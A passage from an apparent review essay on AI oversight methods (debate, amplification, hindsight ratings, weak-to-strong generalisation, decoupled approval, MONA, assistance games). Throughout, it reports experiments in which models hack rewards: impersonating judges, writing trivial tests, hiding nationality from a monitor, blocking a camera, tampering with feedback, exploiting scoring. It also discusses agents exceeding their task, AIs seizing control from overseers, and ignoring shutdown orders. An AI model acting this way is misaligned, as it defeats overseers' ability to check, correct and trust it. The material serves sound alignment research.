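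Mallen suggests that developers raise the reward for cooperation by giving such systems most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. If that made full marks 99.9% certain, the system at 99% would cooperate again. He says this would not work indefinitely, because a still more capable system could pass the new threshold. An aim-pursuer doesn't make this calculation, since taking control from the overseer would defeat the overseer's aims.

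Mallen also describes two ways a fitness-seeker could end up serving someone else's ambitions. First, a single copy might adopt a long-term goal during its work, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and spread the goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. Second, another AI or a person seeking power could offer fitness-seekers the reward they want in exchange for help, since a reward that is easy for developers to provide is also easy for their enemies to provide.

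Noticing the problem early may not be enough either. Developers under pressure might train a model against each kind of cheating they see until they see no more. This could make the model honest, or it could favour models that cheat only where nobody will find out. Mallen calls his analysis speculative and doubts whether a system capable of taking over would still be a fitness-seeker.

### Agreeable words and harmful actions

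People who talk to these models often find them polite, apologetic and apparently eager to obey. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a model that talks this way doesn't seem to be in charge of the part that writes code or prose. He compares it to Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably believed the reassurances he passed on and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. The Soviets would have been wrong to infer Germany's plans from his sincerity.

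MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that ordinary safety training on conversations made their model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Conversational tests alone would have missed the misbehavior.

The analogy fits the Hugging Face agents less well. Schulenburg didn't know about the invasion, but these agents wrote in the reasoning that led to the attack that it was outside their task, and then carried on with it. Two separate parts may also be unnecessary to explain the behavior. If raters reward courtesy in conversation and automatic tests reward a pass in coding, a single system that has learned to satisfy each grader would be agreeable in one setting and ruthless in the other. Whether there are two parts or one, a model's own description of its aims is weak evidence of what it will do on a long task.

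### Does understanding people's aims lead a system to share them?

A more capable model also understands its overseer better, which is a common but incomplete reply to these worries. Without being told what was wrong, the larger model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments repaired about twice as many planted errors as the smaller one. Better understanding should also reduce honest mistakes, such as misreading an overtime rule.

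But a system can understand an aim without adopting it. Christiano's comparison with evolution applies here too, since learning about evolution doesn't usually make people want to maximise their number of descendants. According to the essay on Astral Codex Ten, people ignored what evolution had selected for once birth control let them have sex without having children. The Hugging Face agents are a more direct example, because they understood the limits of their task and crossed them.

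These cases show that understanding an aim doesn't guarantee caring about it, but they don't show that capable systems will usually fail to care. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The evolution analogy can't establish that claim by itself. Evolution couldn't explain its "aims" to early humans, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about people's aims when RL begins, and training may build on that knowledge.

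Understanding can make even a reward-seeker more useful. Mallen expects such a system to adapt quickly when developers change what they reward, perhaps after only reading a description of the new scoring. If developers told it that experts would spend a month examining its safety research, it would try to produce work that held up. This works only while the system believes them, and it would still have no reason to fix a flaw it expected the experts to miss.

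## Does a better informed overseer close the gap?

Many of the failures described so far began with someone who lacked time or information. The payroll overseer skimmed the patch, and the people who accepted a model's wrong answers had only minutes to check each one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar problem with RLHF in general, which trains a model on the supervisor's immediate judgment instead of the one she would reach on reflection. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Most of their methods give the overseer help, so that her ratings come closer to considered approval.

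### Help from copies of the system

Christiano's plan to strengthen Hugh and Arthur together became a training method called amplification. One round has four steps:

1. The overseer takes a question that is too big to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The overseer combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
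4. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

Suppose the payroll overseer has 400 pay slips and no time to check them. They can ask 400 copies of the model to recalculate one slip each, which immediately exposes the patch. Amplification removes mistakes that come from haste or the size of the job. It doesn't help if the overseer splits up the job badly, for example by forgetting to ask about overtime, or if every copy shares a false belief, such as that last year's overtime rule still applies.

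Small errors can also add up. If the final answer depends on 100 smaller ones, and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 97%, but only if the copies make mistakes independently. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification in 2018 on algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of the human overseer. Their tests showed that the training loop could work when somebody already knew how to split up the problem.

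### Critics and debates

A simpler form of help is a critique model, which points out flaws in an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when critiques help a weaker AI judge. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In some runs, the judge also saw a critique.

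In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two it made no difference. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, an error that would reward a model for bad work. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

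Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue before a judge, and each gains only when the other loses. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For example, a critic rewarded for showing that the payroll patch is faulty has an incentive to find a pay slip with the wrong total and show it to the overseer.

Debate can help people correct mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead read a single copy arguing for one claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. So people became more accurate only when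 they read both sides, and even then they were wrong about 42% of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for training because people can't read millions of long attempts and developers increasingly use AI judges.

### Training with debate

These experiments tested the judge without training the debaters. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate after debate training. Training a single advocate to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

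*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate also improves the answers. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics to play both solver and critic, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them as rewards only in a comparison run.

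| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the distance between the first and last rows, which is only 2 percentage points. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Developers without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop training.

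These gains depended on a carefully balanced setup. Without a word limit, the critic quickly learned to win by writing longer critiques, so the researchers limited them to at most 150 words. This limit also restricts how well a critic can explain a subtle error. Using a critic that hadn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using none. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

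### Written grading guides

In rubric-based grading, the judge works through a written list of criteria, such as "recalculate at least one pay slip that includes overtime". This reduces mistakes caused by inattention or by applying different standards to different answers. But the rubric itself can be wrong, like the earlier one that put social harmony above correcting users' errors.

One remedy is to fit the rubric to actual outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, started with records of an AI agent's attempts at tasks and whether each had succeeded. A model repeatedly rewrote the rubric based on the judge's mistakes, and the researchers tested the final rubric on new tasks. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts with this rubric, compared with 17.3% with a generic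 one. The difference is three attempts, and the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly.

The experiment tested only grading. Training against a fixed rubric would reward a model for exploiting whatever the rubric omits. Yang and colleagues warn that the risk of exploitation and shared errors grows as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

### Rating advice after its consequences

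An overseer can also wait to see what happens before giving a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a version that simulates the consequences. A simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products and decides which to buy, if any. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs before the rater judges the chatbot. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper and the rater and simulated the outcomes, so no people gave ratings during training.

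Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three models available has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a perfect purchase as 1.

| Chatbot's answer | Value the shopper expects | Value after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Option A has 8K resolution" | Up to 1 | −1 |
| "None of these has 8K resolution" | 0 | 0 |

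An immediate rating favours the lie, because the lie itself raises the shopper's expectations. A hindsight rating favours the truth. The chatbot's claim can change what the shopper buys, but it can't change the television's resolution. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so even if it makes mistakes, the chatbot can't talk it into a better outcome. Sounding good therefore no longer pays unless it leads to a better decision. (A chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the simulator happens to overrate.)

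Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of the trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. Hindsight corrects an overseer's false predictions if the consequences show up before the rating. The overseer would still miss an overtime error that stayed hidden until an audit two years later. Using real outcomes as rewards carries a separate risk that a system may learn long plans for producing outcomes that merely look good. The training method MONA excludes such rewards for this reason.

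### Helpers with the same blind spots

A critic or judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose a model and its critic are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the critic misses a tenth of the model's errors. If both are wrong on 7% of questions, the critic misses seven-tenths of the model's errors, although its accuracy is still 90%.

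Error consistency measures this overlap:

Error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two 90% accurate models would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. In the second case they agree on 87% + 7% = 94%, so their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

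*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. It found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

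Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Discussion made panels of different models more accurate, but not panels made up of copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

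Assistance may therefore remove an overseer's random errors but leave the predictable ones that the helper and the trained model share. The label-error calculation showed that predictable errors, rather than random ones, favour modelling the overseer.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Even with help, an overseer may remain less capable than the system. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can do better than the supervisor. Researchers usually measure the improvement by the performance gap recovered:

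Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor model at the level of GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap GPT-4 recovered between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scored 60% and GPT-4 would score 80% with correct labels, a score of 70% would recover half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when they also encouraged it to make confident predictions. It did much worse at reward modelling, the task closest to learning what people want.

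A student can beat its supervisor because it doesn't learn every mistake in the labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that training stops before the student has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact rule for a simple class of students:

Student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

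In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to determine which supervisor to trust, so someone has to supply some correct labels.

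Their results cover linear learners, and language models may behave differently. But if the rule holds even roughly for language models, a more capable student brings more knowledge of its own and can also represent more of the supervisor's mistakes, including patterns such as "hurried managers like neat patches".

Later work has tried to identify which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels have generally still performed worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confident but wrong labels can do great damage when conditions change. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors unlike themselves.

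The largest improvement came from AI agents that did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents recovered 97% within five days. However, the supervisor and student were both small models, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. They sometimes exploited the scoring, for example by relying on the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

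### What accurate ratings leave open

Even if these methods made every rating accurately reflect how well the work serves the overseer's aims, they would close only the rating gap. A reward-seeker also does well under a perfect grader, so the motive gap could remain.

Debate gives the judge an accurate signal only if both debaters do their best to win, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment of the same name. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. In the experiment, the solver and critic were the same model, so even though developers would discard the critic's arguments after training, the released system would include whatever the critic had learned about swaying judges. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver fooled the judge less under debate, but they didn't test whether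 the critic's habits appeared in other settings.

Their experiments also show that reward can easily override instructions. They told one critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacks brought more reward. In another run, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to answer correctly because correct answers were rewarded. Training made the critic's behaviour worse and the solver's better.

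Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that better grading can still improve what a model becomes. If training never rewards a coding agent for tampering with tests, the agent is less likely to develop a general willingness to ignore what users want. They consider this the main reason to use debate. The toy model of reward-seeking supports a similar argument. If thinking about the grader raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.6, and better oversight lowers the 0.6 to 0.45, the pressure to think about the grader falls by three-quarters. That pressure might not reach zero even with a perfect grader, because guessing what the grader wants can also help a model work out what an ambiguous task requires.

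The evidence for this reply is encouraging but indirect. The earlier experiments that rewarded cheating suggest that faulty grading can make motives worse. Hindsight training on shopping tasks alone made Liang and colleagues' model somewhat less sycophantic on a general test, while training on immediate ratings made it slightly more sycophantic. Neither result shows what a model trained under accurate grading is pursuing. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model with a judge alone and another with debate, plant conflicting beliefs about the grader and users in each, and compare their grader gaps. If the reply is right, the copy trained with debate should have the smaller gap.

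A perfect grader is also unrealistic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed grader, however intelligent, unless something in training counteracts this. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

Better oversight should do more good early in training than after a model has learned to seek reward, because in the toy model, removing the extra reward for thinking about the grader stops the habit from growing but doesn't reverse what training has already reinforced.

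## Does it help to reward each step by approval and ignore later outcomes?

Developers can change which actions a rating can reinforce, instead of making ratings more accurate. Two training methods derived from Christiano's approval-directed agents do this. In both, the overseer rates each action by how good it looks for the long run, and the system learns to get a good rating for each action separately.

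### Decoupled approval

A system can sometimes corrupt the ratings it learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical assistant trained on user satisfaction that gradually makes its users easier to satisfy. Standard RL encourages this because each action is rated after it has taken effect, so if an action corrupts its own rating, the training process never receives an accurate one.

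Decoupled approval separates the action that the system carries out from the action that the overseer rates:

1. The system draws an action at random from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy, but doesn't carry it out.
3. The overseer rates the query as a choice in the original situation.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

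Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to whatever rating comes next, and the overseer would honestly give 1 for useful work and 0 for pressing the button. Under standard training, pressing earns 10 and work earns 1, so the system learns to press. Under decoupled approval, queries about work and queries about pressing get the extra 10 equally often. If the system presses the button in 20% of rounds, work averages 3 and pressing averages 2, and this difference of 1 stays the same however often the system presses.

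Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for tampering that adds the same amount to every query's rating. The average training update is then the same as with honest ratings. Christiano's example of an action that lifts Hugh's mood fits this assumption. His harder case, in which Arthur could give Hugh alien values, violates it because a manipulated Hugh would rate manipulation higher and leaving him alone lower. In that case, decoupled approval would discourage manipulation only while it stayed fairly rare. It would keep a system that started out honest from learning to manipulate Hugh, but it wouldn't correct one that already manipulated him most of the time.

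In tests of the method, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The positions of some movable blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so it could tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
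| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from judging actions one at a time. Agents trained that way still tampered when they came across the blocks, but they didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. The approval in these tests came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the tests don't show how well the method would work if a human gave mistaken approval.

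### Ignoring what later steps earn

Google DeepMind later developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as weakening a test and then exploiting the weakness. It is often harder to catch, because an early action can undermine the checks on later ones.

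Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected return, which adds later rewards, weighted by γ, to rᵢ, the reward at the current step *i*. A purely short-sighted agent would maximise only rᵢ, and would have no reason to do useful preparation. MONA therefore adds the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

MONA objective = rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can spend weeks on this estimate or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not base it on what happened after the action.

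In an invented example, the payroll overseer asks an AI system to write tests for the overtime calculation and then write the code. Easy tests cover only pay slips without overtime, while thorough tests also cover pay slips with it. All the tests are correct, so either set earns a reward of 1. The code then earns 0.95 with the easy tests and 0.6 with the thorough ones.

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
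|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for the code | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| What ordinary RL compares | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| What MONA compares at the first step | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Ordinary RL (with γ = 1) favours easy tests because they make the second step, writing the code, easier. MONA doesn't count the reward for the code towards the choice of tests, so it favours thorough ones.

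Adding the approval scores to ordinary RL wouldn't be enough, because easy tests would still score 2.05 against 1.9 for thorough tests. To change the result, the overseer's approval of thorough tests would have to exceed its approval of easy tests by more than 0.35, whereas under MONA any lead is enough. MONA therefore differs from process supervision as developers now usually practise it, where they reward each step but still train the system on the sum of the rewards.

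Farquhar and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its objective through that thing. They prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards of the current step and every later one, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step's state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a future hack, but it can still gain by impressing the overseer now.

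### Three experiments

The first experiment resembled the payroll example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted as reward for writing the tests.

With ordinary RL, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that the researchers held back.

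In the second experiment, a model summarised an invented loan application and then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. But they built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although the monitor penalised almost none of its summaries. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply, so the summaries must have carried the information in a form the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

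The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained with ordinary RL still didn't mention it. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The researchers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, while with MONA it learned to push in one box and stop. When the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, it lost the habit. This is evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't only keep an agent from discovering the hack.

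The grid experiments also tested intermediate objectives, which counted the rewards from a limited number of later steps. Counting more steps made the agent more likely to block the camera. But with random errors added to the approval scores, the objective had to count more steps for the agent to do the task well.

### Why didn't the agent write easy tests anyway?

In the AXRP interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, host Daniel Filan questions the first result. If easy and thorough tests earn the same reward, MONA gives a model no reason to avoid the easy ones. Lindner, one of MONA's designers, replies that the grader probably scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If the scores had been exactly equal, the model's initial habits would have determined which kind of test it wrote.

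MONA therefore depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring honest preparation to preparation for a hack. Lindner thinks this is realistic because the early steps of a hack usually look strange, even to someone who can't tell what they are for. That seems plausible for ten copies of one test, but it is less certain for a system that has learned what its overseer finds strange.

### Approval that depends on results

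The rule against using actual results mattered in a variant of the loan experiment. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. Training still covered only one step, but nationality influenced the decisions again because the agent had learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed copy. An overseer who waited for the final result and passed the whole reward back to each step would recreate ordinary RL.

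Hindsight feedback made shopping advice more honest by showing raters the consequences. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to have overseers predict consequences and to use other methods against flattery. The two are compatible because hindsight helps when the main danger is one misleading answer, but becomes riskier when a system can take many actions to arrange a result that only looks good.

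Prediction can also fail. Filan imagines an AI that sets up a company whose profits will come from something disreputable. An overseer who can't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who also foresees their source will object. But an overseer who foresees the profits but not their source will approve, and training will then reinforce the first step of the scheme. Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agrees it could happen if the overseer relied on a prediction market, where some traders might know the scheme would make money and have no reason to explain why.

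Real overseers would also need a way to score steps without having a person judge every one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from simple learned models in the camera experiment. The approval score was one model's estimate of the chance that a move led to the intended behaviour, minus another model's estimate of the chance that it led to hacking.

| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
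|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its analysis but don't show that a new training run would give the same results. The learned version trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The 0% in the last row is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and the 11.9% is weak evidence that it would stay this unhelpful with more training.

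### Problems that fit in one step

MONA would not have prevented the original payroll patch, because submitting it is a single action that the careless overseer rates above the honest repair. Nor would it prevent sycophancy in a single answer. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is already close to MONA, because developers typically train a chatbot on ratings of individual responses. The sycophancy found in such chatbots therefore fairly indicates what one-step training leaves in place.

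*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model trained on single replies scored by a reward model. The scores kept rising, but performance on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined. Training over whole conversations gave similar results, and the model learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

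In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, so an agent capable of only single-step hacks would be an improvement. This depends on the size of a step. Lindner suggests using the largest step in which the system could neither do catastrophic harm nor begin a plan that people couldn't undo. For a very capable system, that step might be too small to be practical, and nobody knows how to measure the limit reliably.

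One commenter worried that long training on judges' predictions would produce actions that pleased the judges and accomplished nothing. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, where an overseer who carelessly approves a click on the menu can still approve going back at the next step, so the agent may be inefficient but not useless. This is reassuring when mistakes are visible and reversible, but the mistake in the payroll patch is neither, at least for the employees whose pay is wrong in the meantime.

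The theorem also describes what training rewards, and an agent's own goals may differ from that. The blog post acknowledges that an agent could decide, for reasons of its own, to take a step that commits it to a harmful plan later. Even if training worked perfectly, the result might be an approval predictor that cares only about the current step or, in Mallen's terms, seeks the highest return with γ set to zero. It would have no reason to prepare future tampering, one of the more dangerous consequences of the motive gap, but it would still choose actions for the approval they bring.

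### Would developers accept the cost?

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't see its value would not have approved it.

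The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. Filan, who follows computer Go, notes that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it, so a panel of experts might have approved it after some thought. Lindner says he often sees excellent research proposals that he couldn't have written. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an action's approval score is the reward an expert would be expected to earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can earn more because it compares all available actions at each step instead of copying the expert's choice.

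Still, using MONA is awkward for a company with competitors. A MONA agent will generally score lower on whatever measure the company uses as its reward, since ordinary RL optimises total reward directly. The benefit shows up only on better tests that the company kept out of training, or as avoided accidents. Collecting careful approval is also expensive. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They hope that a coalition will eventually support designs that are good enough without pursuing maximum performance, but they call this a gamble.

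A company's willingness to use MONA probably depends on how much it trusts its measure of success. Where good automatic tests exist, a rival using ordinary RL could release a visibly better product, so a company would be unlikely to accept MONA's lower performance unless its competitors had to as well. The case for MONA is stronger in work such as safety research, where results are slow and hard to measure. The reward that MONA gives up there may not matter much, as in the test-writing experiment, where the agent with the lower training score wrote the better code.

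Nobody yet knows how much performance would be lost in practice. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed to, partly because the agents available when the project began were too weak to train on longer tasks. He expected this to be much easier with newer models.

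## Can a model be trained to treat ratings as evidence about aims?

A model that pursues the overseer's aims takes a high rating for the payroll patch as a sign that the overseer has missed something. Better grading and step-by-step approval change what training rewards, but neither teaches a model to interpret ratings this way. Theoretical work describes machines that do, and several newer methods are meant to produce something similar in language models.

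### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one payoff:

Payoff at each step = R(situation, person's action, machine's action; θ)

Here θ stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible goal. Since the machine's payoff depends on θ, it has to work out θ from what the person does, including any instructions and ratings they give.

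In this game, a high rating matters only as evidence about θ, and a rating the machine got by trickery provides none. The machine also has a reason to ask questions, because the answers help it choose better actions.

How much a rating reveals depends on who gives it. Suppose an assistant sends a payroll manager a one-page summary and thinks it equally likely that the manager wants a summary or a full breakdown. Bayes' rule gives the effect of praise:

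Odds that the manager wants a summary = odds before × P(praise if they want a summary) / P(praise if they want a breakdown)

The table compares a strict judge with a known flatterer, using invented figures.

| Manager | Chance of praise if they want a summary | Chance of praise if they want a breakdown | Belief in "summary" after praise | Belief in "summary" after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
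| Strict judge | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Flatterer | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

Praise from the strict judge multiplies the odds by 8, while praise from the flatterer multiplies them by only about 1.1. The flatterer's criticism is still informative, because a flatterer rarely criticises anything. An approval predictor would gain little from learning what the flatterer wants, since the summary earns praise at least 85% of the time either way.

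### When the model of the person is wrong

These calculations assume that the assistant knows what kind of manager it has. Suppose the manager is a flatterer who wants a breakdown, but the assistant mistakes them for a strict judge. Each time the flatterer praises a summary, the assistant multiplies the odds that the manager wants a summary by 8, and after three such reports it is 99.8% sure of something false. Even with occasional criticism, the odds in favour of the wrong goal typically grow almost fivefold with each report. If the assistant knew the manager was a flatterer, its belief would move towards the truth, but it would typically need about 65 reports to become 99% sure.

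The assistant could also try to learn the manager's character. It would learn slowly from sending only summaries, because a flatterer who wants a breakdown praises 85% of them and a strict judge who wants summaries praises 80%. Sending one breakdown would help much more, because the flatterer would almost certainly praise it and the strict judge probably wouldn't. But this works only if the assistant's list of possible characters is roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can separate a person's goals from their mistakes from behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply assumptions about how people err.

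Wrong assumptions can also undo a safety benefit of the theory. A machine that is unsure of the person's goal has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this reason can disappear if the designers make a mistake in the set of goals the machine considers. The machine may then be so confident about what the person wants that the order doesn't lead it to stop.

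For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) scaled them up to a building task based on Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a structure without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the player has in mind. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, with a neural network that predicts both the player's next actions and the unknown payoff, so that the assistant can plan while the goal is still uncertain. It did better in simulation than standard RL and imitation learning. In a study with real players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

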